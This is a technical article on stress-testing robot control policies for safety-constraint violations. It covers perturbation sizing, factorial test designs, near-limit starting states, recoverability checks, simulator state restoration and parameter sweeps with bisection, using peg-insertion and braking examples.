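The limit was set by tuning, with a size parameter of 0.06 for a simulated hopping robot and 0.3 for a simulated arm. Tuning is reasonable for a planning method, where the aim is better performance, but the resulting values don't describe any physical error.

The same numerical limit can allow very different physical changes when applied to different quantities. For a joint angle, a limit of 0.05 means 0.05 radians, or 2.9 degrees, which moves the gripper of a 70 cm arm by 35 mm and would suggest a broken sensor. For a joint velocity, it means 0.05 radians per second, which moves the same gripper by less than 2 mm over a 50-millisecond control step and could be ordinary noise.

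Dividing each disturbance by the typical error $\sigma_i$ of its own quantity fixes this:

$$\sqrt{\sum_i \left(\frac{\delta_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2} \le k.$$

If typical errors are 0.001 radians in angle and 0.02 radians per second in velocity, $k = 2$ allows an error of 0.002 radians in the angle alone or 0.04 radians per second in the velocity alone. The largest allowed disturbance also depends on whether the limit applies to each input separately or to the length of the whole disturbance vector. One insertion policy of Goel and colleagues receives 24 numbers. If each may be off by $\epsilon$ independently, the vector can have length $\sqrt{24}\,\epsilon$, almost five times what a limit of $\epsilon$ on its length would allow.

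Those 24 numbers include the gripper's pose, the target's pose and the displacement between them. Disturbing each number separately can produce a displacement that doesn't match the two poses. It is more realistic to disturb the estimate of the target's position and then recompute everything that depends on it.

### Single changes and combinations

In experimental design, each thing the tester varies is called a factor, each of its settings is a level, and each combination of settings is a cell. Changing one factor while keeping the rest nominal makes the cause of any new violation clear, but it cannot show an interaction, where the effect of one factor depends on the level of another.

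Two perturbations that are tolerable separately can cause failure when combined. With a friction coefficient of 0.60 and a wall force of 12 N, the arm needs to push the peg with 7.2 N. Raising either the coefficient to 0.70 or the wall force to 14 N increases this to 8.4 N, which is still within a 9 N limit. Raising both increases it to 9.8 N, and every insertion fails.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, define a number for such effects. Let $s_{00}$ be the success rate without changes, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ the rates with one change each, and $s_{11}$ the rate with both. Their measure is the covariance between the two changes among successful trials, with the four conditions weighted equally. It simplifies to

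$$\Delta = \frac{s_{11}s_{00} - s_{10}s_{01}}{(s_{00}+s_{10}+s_{01}+s_{11})^2}.$$

A negative $\Delta$ means the combination does more harm than the separate effects would suggest. For a safety test, the share of rollouts without a violation can replace the success rate. In the peg example these shares are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so $\Delta = (0 - 1)/9 \approx -0.11$. The size of $\Delta$ is hard to interpret, so it is simpler to compare $s_{11}$ with $s_{10}s_{01}/s_{00}$, the value expected without an interaction, which is 1 here.

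Testing every combination of perturbations can reveal interactions between them, but six factors at three levels each give $3^6 = 729$ combinations. At 50 rollouts per combination, that is 36,450 rollouts for one policy.

| Design for six factors | Cells | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Full grid, three levels | 729 | Only time |
| One factor at a time | 13 | All interactions |
| One or two factors at a time, the rest nominal | 73 | Interactions among three or more factors |
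| All combinations of low and high | 64 | Effects that appear only at middle levels |
| A suitable half of those 64 | 32 | The same, plus the ability to separate some interactions from each other |
| Every pair of levels together at least once | about 12 | Usually, the ability to tell which combination is to blame |

Skipping the middle levels is risky when harm doesn't grow steadily with the size of the perturbation. For example, a medium gap might let a peg tilt and wedge, while a tight gap keeps it straight and a wide one leaves it room to recover.

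The choice of factors can also bias a comparison. Herremans and colleagues varied the hopping robot's torso mass and friction, the parameters an earlier study had varied, to avoid picking ones that favoured their own method. They tested the changes singly and in pairs, but measured reward rather than violations. A tester can guard against the same bias by deciding on the full set of perturbations before running the policy.

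### Which changes affected safety

Peng and colleagues changed one factor at a time in their 200 household tasks. Each task has an unperturbed version and four variants: a recoloured main object, an instruction reworded with fixed synonyms such as "lift" for "pick up", moved objects, and the same table arrangement in another room. The safety rules, goal, robot and cameras stay the same. Each policy ran three times in each of the 1,000 scenes, for 600 rollouts per condition.

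Adding up the published counts gives these results for the four fine-tuned models. Each cell shows compliant successes as a percentage of all rollouts, followed by violations as a percentage of engaged rollouts.

| Policy | Unperturbed | Colour | Wording | Location | Room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 29.8 / 20.9 | 23.7 / 22.9 | 26.5 / 25.4 | 26.3 / 25.6 | 21.8 / 24.5 |
| π0 | 27.0 / 24.9 | 26.5 / 23.6 | 26.7 / 25.4 | 21.3 / 29.7 | 22.3 / 26.0 |
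| GR00T N1.6 | 15.5 / 32.2 | 13.7 / 36.5 | 16.0 / 30.0 | 13.8 / 30.9 | 13.0 / 32.1 |
| SmolVLA | 7.5 / 42.1 | 6.7 / 39.3 | 0.5 / 42.2 | 5.7 / 36.2 | 7.3 / 35.0 |

Differences of four or five points in the violation rates are less than two standard errors, even if we treat all rollouts as independent, so most of these changes could be due to chance. Some of the larger effects were only on success. For example, rewording the instruction nearly eliminated SmolVLA's compliant successes, but its engaged rollouts were no more dangerous. Its overall violation rate fell from 37% to 31% because it engaged less often.

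Much of the drop in compliant success reflects a loss of competence, though Peng and colleagues treat it as a measure of how well safety carries over to new conditions. π0.5 had 37 fewer compliant successes after recolouring, and 25 of those losses were in tasks that involve taking an object out of crowded tableware. No rollout of any policy broke a rule in those tasks, so the 25 losses came from π0.5 completing the tasks less often.

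Moving the objects had the clearest effect on safety, but only in some tasks and for some models. In the tasks of putting something in a drawer or cabinet, π0 broke a rule in 33 of 105 engaged rollouts without the change and in 55 of 102 with it. For π0.5 the count rose from 31 of 104 to 43 of 101, while the rates of the other two models barely changed.

In the jar-closing tasks, the same kind of change made π0.5 look slightly safer overall, as violations fell from 30 to 27 in 78 rollouts. But the number of rollouts in which it engaged fell from 77 to 40, so the share of engaged rollouts with a violation rose from 39% to about two-thirds. Part of that rise may be due to which scenes it still engaged with.

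The distances also differed between kinds of task. In Peng and colleagues' examples, the objects moved about 2.5 cm in a tableware task and 28 cm in a jar task. Comparing the two therefore mixes the effect of distance with the effect of the task. Each scene also has only one version of each change, so the results cannot show at what distance violations begin.

Li and colleagues tested a more direct threat to safety by placing 6 to 15 obstacles in the space that the arm passes through in a successful demonstration. They ran three vision-language-action models, π0, π0.5 and X-VLA, on 80 tasks. Each model attempted each task 20 times without the obstacles and 20 times with them, for 1,600 rollouts per model in each condition.

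| Policy | Completed, clear → cluttered | Compliant success | Harmful collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 70% → 61% | 66% → 48% | 12% → 32% |
| π0 | 60% → 47% | 56% → 33% | 15% → 45% |
| X-VLA | 50% → 40% | 47% → 28% | 9% → 39% |

Clutter reduced task completion moderately but at least doubled the collision rate. Nearly all the new collisions were with loose objects, and collisions with furniture didn't increase. Most of the effect had already appeared at six obstacles, with little further change up to 15. The useful range for a near-boundary test is therefore one to five obstacles, which the benchmark skips.

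Li and colleagues tested the other changes on 12 tasks of medium difficulty. Harder wordings of the instruction lowered completion by 6 to 8 percentage points and raised collisions by 1 to 5. Unfamiliar objects and materials changed completion by at most one point, but collisions rose by five points for π0 and three for π0.5, and fell by one for X-VLA. A test that measured only success would have missed these changes in collisions. Completion rose slightly under changes in lighting, blur and image shift. Li and colleagues attribute part of a five-point gain under image shift to random variation, and a five-point rise in collisions could also be partly random. They also averaged these results over clear and cluttered scenes, which hides any interaction between clutter and the other changes.

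From these results Li and colleagues conclude that current policies are much more sensitive to wording than to what the camera sees. Fei and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. They applied seven kinds of change to ten models and measured only task success. Changing the camera's viewpoint or field of view cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 97% to 60%, and from 95% to 17% in a version without a wrist camera. Changing the arm's starting pose cut π0's success rate from 94% to 7%. The two benchmarks differ in their models and training data, but also in the sizes of the changes they apply, and a new viewpoint alters an image far more than a shift of 5 pixels. A ranking of factors therefore holds only for the sizes that the tester chose.

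A small effect may also mean that the policy ignores the input. OpenVLA-OFT performed fairly well on reworded instructions, but on one group of tasks it did about as well with no instruction. When the instruction named a different object, success fell almost to zero, and the robot often still went for the original object. Such a policy can pass a wording test and still handle an object that a person has told it to leave alone.

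### Generating object shapes

Goel and colleagues automatically search for shapes that a particular policy performs badly on, which none of these benchmarks does. They represent the object as a triangle mesh and choose some points to move, called handles, and others to hold still, called anchors. A solver then smoothly deforms the rest of the surface. A person picks the handles, or a vision-language model proposes them from pictures of the object.

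The search starts with ten slightly deformed versions. The unchanged policy attempts the task with each one in simulation, and the search keeps the versions with the lowest success. It then copies these, randomly moves half of their handles, and tests again. The search runs for ten rounds. With 128 rollouts per shape, an insertion search uses about 12,800 rollouts. Each search took between half an hour and four hours on a single graphics card.

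In simulation, the worst shapes reduced the success of an insertion policy by 74% relative to the original plug, using handles chosen by a person. For grasping, handles proposed by the vision-language model gave an average reduction of 76% over 22 objects. The failures were not confined to the simulator. With 3D-printed plugs on a physical arm, success fell from 90% with the original to 22.5% and 55% with two of the generated shapes, in 40 trials each. (Retraining on the generated shapes recovered most of the loss.)

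To keep the shapes close to the original, Goel and colleagues can also cap the average distance that the $M$ handles move:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\|d_i\| \le \tau.$$

If a candidate's average handle movement exceeds the cap, all its movements are shrunk by the same factor. With the cap in place, the reductions were still 61% for insertion and 58% for grasping. But capping the average doesn't keep every point within a manufacturing tolerance. With ten handles and a cap of 0.02 mm, one handle could move by 0.2 mm while the others stay still, and the part would fail an inspection that allows 0.02 mm at every point. A tester who wants only acceptable parts has to cap the largest movement and also check the finished mesh, because the surface between handles moves too.

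The search looks for task failures, so it counts a plug that stops gently at the rim the same as one the arm crushes. To look for unsafe shapes, a tester can score each candidate by the lowest force margins in its rollouts. Either way, the search returns the worst of about 100 shapes, which doesn't show how often real parts would cause problems.

*RoboMD* (2024) uses a reinforcement-learning agent to search for scene changes that make a policy fail. Goel and colleagues point out that this approach usually needs a list of scene attributes to vary, and such a list suits colours and lighting better than fine details of shape.

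### A suite for one insertion task

The peg in *Manifold Generative Annealing for Contact Constraint-aware Impedance Control with Reinforcement Learning Prior* is 20 by 12 mm in cross-section and 50 mm long. It has to go at least 32 mm into the socket, with a sideways error of at most 1.2 mm. The example suite below also requires the force along the peg to stay below 7.5 N, which is within the range He and Deng used. The measurements and training ranges are invented, but a tester would need the same kinds of evidence.

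| Factor | Low, nominal, high | Reason for the size | Range in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction coefficient | 0.24, 0.30, 0.36 | Two standard deviations in repeated sliding tests | 0.20 to 0.40 |
| Gap between peg and socket | 0.04, 0.08, 0.12 mm | Limits of the tolerances on the drawing | 0.08 mm only |
| Fixture stiffness | 15, 20, 25 N/mm | Softest and stiffest of the fixtures in use | 20 N/mm only |
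| Error in reported socket position | −0.8, 0, +0.8 mm | Largest offset found when checking the camera | −1 to +1 mm |
| Force-sensor offset | −0.2, 0, +0.2 N | Largest drift between two zeroings | None |
| Delay | 10, 20, 40 ms | 1st percentile, median and 99th percentile of logged delays | 20 ms only |

The position error and sensor offset stay constant throughout a rollout because they represent calibration errors and slow drift, which also stay constant over that time. The policy cannot observe any of the six factors directly. The suite leaves out external pushes because the robot works in an enclosure, and changes in mass because a plastic peg of this size weighs only about 15 grams. Perturbations to camera images and instructions don't apply because this policy receives only positions and forces.

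Before testing the policy, the tester should run a slow scripted insertion under every combination of perturbations in the plan. If the scripted insertion cannot finish while staying below 7.5 N under some combination, the tester wouldn't learn much about the policy from a violation under that combination. Peng and colleagues apply a similar check to their starting scenes, rejecting any in which an object is out of reach or a safety rule is already broken.

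The 13 one-factor cells come first. They show which end of each range brings the force closer to its limit. The tester codes that end as +1 and the other as −1, then runs all 32 combinations of the first five factors, setting the sixth by

$$x_6 = x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5.$$

This selects half of the 64 possible combinations, including the one with all six factors at their worse end. The whole suite has 45 cells instead of 729. If a combination causes a violation that none of its single changes caused, the tester can return one factor at a time to its nominal value to see which factors the violation depends on.

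## Starting the controller in states close to a limit

In a typical peg insertion, the arm crosses free space, touches the rim and pushes the peg in. The margin may be below 1 N for only a fraction of a second. To test what the policy does during that time, a tester can start the policy with the robot already in a state with little margin.

### Three ways to get there

The simplest source of states close to a limit is saved rollouts. The tester saves the simulator's state and the margin at every step, then picks moments when the margin was small but positive, say between 0.3 and 1 N. One state per rollout is usually enough, because neighbouring steps are nearly identical. The policy can reach these states, because it has already been in them. But restoring one unchanged in a deterministic simulator only repeats a rollout whose outcome the tester already knows, so the tester also needs to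 change something at the restart, such as the friction, to learn anything new.

Outcomes recorded during training are unreliable here because the policy was still changing. In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated humanoid that has to stay upright for 300 steps. Its starts differ by up to 0.03 in each of the 47 numbers that describe its posture and motion. When the team re-ran 10,658 starts from the training log with the final policy, 845 outcomes changed. The humanoid now stayed upright from well over half of the starts recorded as falls.

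A second way is to replay a recorded sequence of actions from the normal start and hand control to the controller partway through. This needs no access to the simulator's internal state, but the simulator must respond the same way each time. *Replaying/Converting Trajectories*, a documentation page for ManiSkill's simulated manipulation tasks, warns that replays can fail when a task needs high precision or when the object moves relative to the gripper. The CPU and GPU versions of the simulator also behave slightly differently given the same start and actions. A tester should therefore measure the margin at the handover instead of assuming it matches the recording.

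The third way is to search for dangerous states that no recorded run contains, which usually finds more failures than random sampling. In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025), methods that repeatedly modify earlier test inputs found more faults than random testing in every problem except a lunar-landing game, where the two did equally well. Xu and colleagues trained a model on the humanoid's training log to predict which starts would end in a fall. Each search produced 50 starts, of which an average of 21.5 led to new failures, compared with at most 4 for random testing and for a method without such a model.

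When a search looks only for failures, the easiest ones to find may be those that no controller could have avoided.

### Starts that no controller could survive

Suppose a mobile robot is driving towards a wall at 2 m/s and can brake at up to 4 m/s². Its stopping distance is

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{2^2}{2 \times 4} = 0.5 \text{ m}.$$

If the test starts 0.4 m from the wall, the margin is positive, but the robot will hit the wall whatever the policy does, so the collision does not count against the policy. From 0.6 m, a robot that brakes fully within 0.05 seconds stops in time, so a collision from that distance counts against the policy.

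A state is recoverable if at least one controller, using the same motors, can avoid a violation when started there, and unrecoverable if none can. The most useful starting states are recoverable but close to unrecoverable ones. Testers can also use an unrecoverable state to tell a good policy from a bad one if they measure how severe the violation is. A policy that brakes fully from 0.4 m hits the wall at about 0.9 m/s, while one that never brakes hits it at 2 m/s.

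The tester should compute the line between recoverable and unrecoverable starts with the simulator's own equations. In the simulated emergency-braking task in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026), the vehicle travels at its old speed for a whole time step before braking slows it. With a step of 0.1 seconds, the robot above would need 0.6 m to stop, so a start at 0.55 m would be recoverable according to the formula but not in the simulator. Hao and colleagues found the line by simulating maximum braking from a dense grid of distances and speeds.

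Five policies, each trained with a different method, were then run from the same 15 starts. Two stopped in time from all 15, which shows that every start was recoverable. The other three each failed to stop in time from at least one start, although their training methods all included a safety constraint.

### Boundary states from a backtracking search

*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler et al., 2022) presents a way to find recoverable starts next to unrecoverable ones without a formula for either. It calls a state *bad* if every policy is certain to reach an unsafe state from it. A *boundary state* is not bad itself, but at least one available action can lead from it to a bad state. For the braking robot, this is a state in which braking still works but would be too late one step later.

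The method finds these states with a depth-first search:

1. From the starting state, the search tries an action, then another from the resulting state, and continues until it reaches the goal or an unsafe state.
2. After an unsafe state, it goes back one state and tries the next action. If it has tried every action from a state without success, it marks that state as explored and goes back further.
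3. When it reaches the goal, it stops. The successful path, without the abandoned branches, is the reference run. A state on this path is a boundary state if the search had to back out of a branch that began there.

The reference run continues from each boundary state to the goal, so it also demonstrates that the state is recoverable.

If the environment is random, the search has to repeat each action to see its possible results. To observe an outcome of probability $p$ at least once with confidence $c$, it needs

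$$n = \frac{\log(1-c)}{\log(1-p)}$$

repetitions, or 22 for an outcome with a 10% chance and a confidence of 90%. That confidence applies to one outcome of one action. Over 100 actions that each have such an outcome, the search would miss about ten of them.

The search can also mislabel states. It never enters the same state twice, so it may back out of a state only because every action there leads to a state it has already visited. This cannot happen if movement goes only one way, as in a game where the character always runs right. But a robot arm can retrace its path, so a tester should check that the abandoned branches lead to violations.

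Tappler and colleagues build three test suites from the reference run. The simple suite replays the run's actions up to each boundary state and then gives the policy control. The interval suite also gives the policy control at states on the reference run a few steps before and after each boundary state. The third suite stops the replay $k$ steps before a boundary state and tries every possible sequence of $k$ actions before giving the policy control. With five available actions and $k = 2$, this gives 25 tests per boundary state. Some of these sequences may lead to a bad state, so a failure in this suite needs a separate check that the policy started from a recoverable state.

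The team tested agents trained to play the video game Super Mario Bros. with different sets of moves, and counted losing a life as a safety violation. They ran every test ten times, letting the agent play for 40 steps after each handover. After 80,000 training episodes, an agent that could only run fast and jump to the right failed 10% of the simple tests, while the agent with the most moves failed about 38%. For the agent with the most moves, the interval suite also exposed violations at two boundary states where the simple suite had found none. A difference of a few steps in the handover can determine whether a test reveals a weakness.

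Higher reward often went with fewer failures, with a correlation of −0.7 between average reward and failure rate across agents, training stages and suites. To make safety matter more in training, the team gave rewards less often while keeping the penalty for losing a life. After 20,000 episodes, however, the resulting agents failed more often in all but one comparison. The agent with the most moves did become safe at one boundary state where its counterpart, trained for longer with the normal reward, had failed, an improvement that an average over all starts would hide.

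*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) presents a rival to Tappler and colleagues' method, called STARLA. It argues that trying every action repeatedly is slow, that a reference run may be hard to find, and that a single run may not pass near every danger. For example, a run in which a robot inserts a peg from the left does not test for jams on the right. These objections are sound, though a tester can cover more dangers by searching for several different reference runs. The paper also says that Tappler and colleagues' method works only for policies that choose actions at random, which is hard to reconcile with their definition of a policy as a fixed choice of action in each state.

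### From a game to continuous control

Robots can have far too many possible actions to test them all. If each of an arm's seven joints can move forwards, move backwards or stay still, there are $3^7 = 2{,}187$ possible actions, and the third suite with $k = 2$ would need about 4.8 million tests per boundary state. A tester could instead search over a few short movements, such as pushing 1 mm further, backing off or tilting the peg. With six such movements, the suite would need 36 tests per boundary state, but the search could miss dangers that arise only with finer movements.

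*Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) tests neural networks that steer a simulated car from camera images. An autopilot that knows the car's exact position first drives along the middle of the lane, and a search picks starting states from that run. The search then changes the car's position, heading or speed in increasingly difficult steps. It looks for two starting states within 0.4 m, 3 km/h and 7.2 degrees of each other, where the network keeps the car in its lane for 12.5 seconds from one but not from the other. In one pair with the same position and heading, the car stayed in its lane when it started at about 24 km/h but left it when it started at about 27 km/h.

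All four networks could drive two laps from the normal start without leaving the lane. Searches of at most 400 simulations, plus repeats, still found an average of 10.7 pairs each for the least-trained network and 5.9 for the best one. Outcomes this close to failure vary from run to run, partly because the camera images arrive at slightly different times. Biagiola and Tonella therefore re-ran each pair three times and kept it if the result held at least twice. In a later check, however, they kept any pair that held at least once in ten repetitions. A safety test should report how often each start led to a violation.

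They call a start "non-recoverable" if the tested network fails from it, even if another controller could succeed. To find out how many of these failures were avoidable, they ran the autopilot from the same starts. It stayed in its lane in 89% of runs from the starts where the best network had failed, and in 99 to 100% of runs from those where the other three had failed. Most of the failures were therefore avoidable. Xu and colleagues test a humanoid, which is closer to a contact-rich robot task, but they do not report a comparable check, so some of its falls may have been unavoidable.

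### Checking recoverability when contact rules out a formula

Suppose a peg is tilted in its hole and already pressing with 7 N, under a limit of 7.5 N. Whether the arm can remove it safely depends on which surfaces stick and which slide, so there is no simple calculation like the one for stopping distance. The tester can instead run a reference controller from the same state, for example one that stops pushing and slowly pulls the peg out along the axis of the hole. If the force stays below 7.5 N, the tested controller could have avoided the violation. The reference controller has to finish the insertion to show that the robot could also have completed the task.

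If the reference controller fails, another one might still succeed. The tester can try other withdrawal speeds, or a planner that simulates thousands of action sequences from the saved state. If none of them works, it is still unknown whether any controller could stay within the limit from that start, and the results should list it separately. In a random environment, a single success by the reference controller may be luck, so the tester has to compare violation rates. If the policy breaks the limit in 40% of runs from a start, a reference rate of 2% is much stronger evidence against the policy than a rate of 35%.

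The reference controller must have the same motor limits and delays as the policy. It can have better information, as the autopilot did, but then its success shows only that recovery was physically possible. If the policy's observations don't include the peg's tilt, they may not have been enough to determine which action was safe. Running the reference controller on the policy's observations helps to distinguish a poor decision from missing information.

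A reachability calculation answers the same question for many states at once. Let $m(x)$ be the margin in state $x$, and $f(x,u)$ the state that follows from it after action $u$. Starting with $V_0(x) = m(x)$, the calculation repeats

$$V_{k+1}(x) = \min\Big(m(x),\; \max_u V_k\big(f(x,u)\big)\Big).$$

After $k$ rounds, $V_k(x)$ is the lowest margin over the next $k$ steps under the best possible actions. A state with a negative value is unrecoverable. For the robot driving at 2 m/s, with very short time steps, the value settles at −0.1 m if it starts 0.4 m from the wall and +0.1 m if it starts 0.6 m away.

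The braking problem has two variables, distance and speed, so a grid with 100 values of each has 10,000 states. A peg moving in a vertical plane has six variables (two position coordinates, a tilt and three velocities), so a grid with 100 values of each has $10^{12}$ states. Reachability calculations for contact-rich tasks therefore usually need a simplified model, and starting states near the calculated limit must still be checked in the full simulator.

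*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes another test, which needs no reference controller. It reports a bug when a policy solves a problem but fails an easier version of it. Removing an obstacle usually makes a task easier, but widening the hole in a peg-insertion task may not, because a looser peg can wedge.

### Restoring a state that includes contact

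Restoring only the positions and velocities can change the contact forces. *Simulation*, part of the documentation for the widely used physics simulator MuJoCo, lists everything that determines the next simulation step, including the actuators' internal state, stored delays and current control signals. The tester also has to restore any information stored in the policy and the robot's control software.

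| What is missing | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Commanded position | An arm pressing with 7 N suddenly presses with none |
| Actuator's internal state | The grip weakens and the part slips |
| Delayed commands and readings | The policy reacts faster or slower than it should |
| Recent observations | A moving object looks stationary |
| Rest of a planned action sequence | The policy makes a new plan earlier than it normally would |
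| Contact solver's starting guess | Tiny differences grow over the rollout |
| Changed friction or stiffness | The test runs with the nominal physics |

The Mario agents receive the last four frames of the game because a single image does not show whether the character is rising or falling. Replaying actions up to the handover fills this history with the right frames. A tester who restores a state directly has to restore the history too, or restore a state from a few steps earlier and feed observations to the policy while recorded actions control the robot.

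The solver's starting guess can also affect the test result. Simulators often calculate contact forces by repeatedly improving a guess, starting from the previous step's solution. According to MuJoCo's documentation, a different guess has no perceptible effect on the solution if the solver converges, but even tiny differences can grow exponentially over many steps. If a rollout has a margin of 0.02 N, this growth may be enough to turn a pass into a violation.

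Editing a saved state can also push two bodies into each other. If the tester lowers a peg 0.5 mm into a surface with a stiffness of 20 N/mm, the simulator produces a force of 10 N before the policy acts. It is better to recalculate the contact forces before the first step and discard starts that already exceed the limit than to reject every overlap, because some simulators represent ordinary contact by letting bodies overlap slightly. The tester should then hold the last command for a few steps to check that the force doesn't jump.

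ubi-coro's *Restoring the MuJoCo State*, a software guide, recommends recalculating derived quantities after every restore and resetting the random number generators. Its example compares the saved numbers with the restored ones, which cannot reveal anything that the tester forgot to save. A stronger check is to save a state during contact, let the policy continue for a few hundred steps, restore the state and run the same steps again. The two force curves should match.

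In the simulator Genesis, restoring a saved state through the reset function makes it the new default start, according to Genesis World's *Checkpoints and simulation state*. If that state is close to a limit, later "nominal" rollouts would also begin there. RoboVerse's *Replayable episodes* describes a file format that stores the physics time step, random seed, software versions and device with each run, which helps a tester find out why a replay differs.

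### States the policy would never reach

A starting state can be physically valid and recoverable but still irrelevant. The backtracking search chooses its own actions, so its reference run may pass through states that the tested policy never enters. Zolfagharian and colleagues criticize tests that alter an agent's state directly for a similar reason.

STARLA has a version of this problem because it builds new test episodes by joining parts of old ones where the agent's estimates of its available actions are similar. Zolfagharian and colleagues argue that the joined states are physically similar because they have a high cosine similarity, which compares the proportions of two lists of numbers but not how large the numbers are. A pole leaning by 1 degree and falling at 2 degrees per second has a perfect cosine similarity with one leaning by 10 degrees and falling at 20 degrees per second.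 Their other safeguard, running each new episode to check it, is more convincing.

The best evidence that a starting state is relevant is a rollout that reaches it. If a 0.8 mm error in the reported socket position leads the policy from its normal start to a similar tilt and force, a state like it could occur in use. If no perturbation in the suite leads there, the starting state may still represent a rare event, such as a person bumping the arm, but its results belong in a separate category.

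How often the policy reaches such states in ordinary rollouts also affects how to interpret the failure rate. Suppose a policy breaks a limit from 38% of the chosen starts but reaches comparable states in only 2% of ordinary rollouts. If the chosen starts are typical of the states it reaches, those states would lead to violations in about 0.8% of rollouts.

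## Changing physics and limits step by step

A sweep is a series of tests in which one quantity, such as friction or the force limit, changes in small steps while everything else stays the same. Each rollout begins from the robot's normal starting conditions, so if the margin becomes small, the policy brought the robot there. A sweep can locate the value at which violations begin, while testing only the two ends of the range can reveal a violation but not where violations start.

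### Running a sweep

Before the first rollout, the tester must freeze the policy's network weights and the running averages that many training programs use to rescale observations. If those averages keep updating, the policy at the end of the sweep differs from the one at the start. Many policies also choose actions partly at random during training. The tester can keep or remove this randomness, depending on how the robot will run in practice, but must do the same at every step of the sweep.

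The tester then saves a set of starting conditions and runs all of them at every step. Each start needs its own random seed for sensor noise and other random effects. If all rollouts share one stream of random numbers, a rollout that ends early changes the noise in every later one.

Suppose the peg in the opening example, with 12 N from the walls and a 9 N limit, now starts at one of ten slight tilts, which add 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 N to the required push. A sweep over friction gives these results:

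| Friction coefficient | Median margin | Lowest margin | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | +0.87 N | +0.42 N | 0% |
| 0.66 | +0.63 N | +0.18 N | 0% |
| 0.68 | +0.39 N | −0.06 N | 10% |
| 0.70 | +0.15 N | −0.30 N | 30% |
| 0.72 | −0.09 N | −0.54 N | 60% |
| 0.74 | −0.33 N | −0.78 N | 80% |
| 0.76 | −0.57 N | −1.02 N | 100% |

The violation rate is zero at both 0.64 and 0.66, but the lowest margin drops by 0.24 N between them. At that pace, it would reach zero at about 0.675. Real margins rarely fall in a straight line, but plotting the margin next to the violation rate gives some warning before the first violation.

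Reusing the same starts makes such a trend visible. If each step used ten new random tilts instead, the largest tilt might add 0.9 N at one step and 0.7 N at the next. That difference alone would raise the lowest margin by 0.2 N and hide most of the effect of friction.

Changing one quantity often changes others. Simulators usually have one friction coefficient for surfaces at rest and another for sliding surfaces. When He and Deng varied friction, they kept the ratio between the two constant. Lengthening a robot's torso also makes it heavier if the simulator calculates mass from density. A sweep is therefore hard to repeat unless the tester reports what stayed fixed.

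### Narrowing the gap by bisection

Once a sweep has found one value without violations and another with many, bisection can narrow the gap between them. The tester runs the policy at the midpoint. If the constraint holds there, the midpoint becomes the new safe end; otherwise it becomes the new unsafe end. After $k$ rounds, a gap of width $w$ shrinks to $w/2^k$. Starting from friction coefficients of 0.60 and 0.80, five rounds leave a gap of about 0.006. A sweep with steps that small would need 31 values between the two ends.

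Random variation can make bisection search the wrong half of the range. In the example, violations begin at a coefficient of 0.675. The first midpoint is 0.70, where 30% of the starts lead to a violation, so a single rollout from a random start has a 70% chance of passing. If it passes, the search continues only between 0.70 and 0.80, and the answer will be too high however many rounds follow. Ten random rollouts at 0.70 would all pass only about 3% of the time, but at 0.68, where the violation rate is 10%, all ten would pass about 35% of the time.

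A tester who saves the starts can bisect the coefficient separately for each one. The start with the largest tilt breaks the limit above a coefficient of 0.675, and the start with no tilt breaks it above 0.75. The violation rate at a given coefficient is then the share of starts whose threshold lies below it. This works well in a deterministic simulator, but in a nondeterministic one, a start close to its threshold may pass in one run and fail in the next, as happened in Biagiola and Tonella's driving tests.

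Bisection also goes wrong if the result changes more than once between the two ends. Suppose a policy pushes at full speed until it senses strong resistance and then slows down. Between 0.66 and 0.69, the resistance might be too weak to make it slow down but strong enough to push the force over the limit. From 0.69 to 0.77, the policy slows down and stays within the limit, and above 0.77 even a slow insertion needs too much force. Bisection between 0.60 and 0.80 tests 0.70 first, finds no violation, and ends up at 0.77, missing the violations between 0.66 and 0.69.

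A coarse sweep in steps of 0.02 would have caught them at 0.66 and 0.68. Sweeping first and then bisecting wherever the result changes is therefore safer, although the sweep can still miss an unsafe range narrower than its steps.

### A friction sweep on an insertion policy

In He and Deng's simulation, a robot arm has 25 seconds to push a peg 30 mm into a hole tilted by about 17 degrees. A soft sleeve inside the hole provides repeatable resistance. The force limit covers only force along the hole's axis, which the simulator checks 120 times per second. The policy makes small corrections to the arm's pose and sets how fast the peg advances. It also requests a gain, which determines how strongly the arm corrects a position error, and the control software keeps this gain within a permitted range.

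The policy receives the force limit as an input but not the friction coefficient. He and Deng trained it with five seeds, on coefficients from 0.60 to 1.10 and limits from 6.5 to 9.0 N, with extra training at high friction and tight limits. They then froze all five policies and varied the friction. For each friction value, they ran 32 rollouts per seed for every combination of three force limits and three gain ranges, or 1,440 rollouts per value.

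Compliant success stayed above 72% throughout the training range, although it did not fall steadily as friction rose. Outside the range, it was 100% at a friction coefficient of 0.45 and 14.9% at 1.25. He and Deng tested nothing between 1.10 and 1.25, so most of the drop happens in that interval. Three rounds of bisection would narrow that interval to a width of about 0.02.

They also changed other conditions and compared the policy with two alternatives. One was a policy trained the same way but without the force limit as an input. The other was a controller without any learning, with its gain fixed at the middle of the permitted range. The table gives compliant success.

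| Change | Policy | Policy without the limit as input | Fixed-gain controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction 0.45 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Friction 1.25 | 14.9% | 15.8% | 0% |
| Contact 25% softer | 94.8% | 92.7% | 34.6% |
| Contact 25% stiffer | 32.5% | 29.3% | 0.7% |
| Twice the variation in fixture pose | 84.6% | 82.6% | 32.6% |
| Sensor noise | 94.4% | 91.5% | 34.6% |
| Most demanding changes combined | 0% | 0% | 0% |

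A simple calculation suggests why stiffness matters so much. Under training conditions, the force peaked at 6.7 N on average. If the peg pressed equally far into a sleeve that was 25% stiffer, the peak would be about 8.4 N, which exceeds most of the limits in the training range. The tests at 25% softer and 25% stiffer do not show at which stiffness between them problems begin, so a sweep of stiffness would be more useful than either test.

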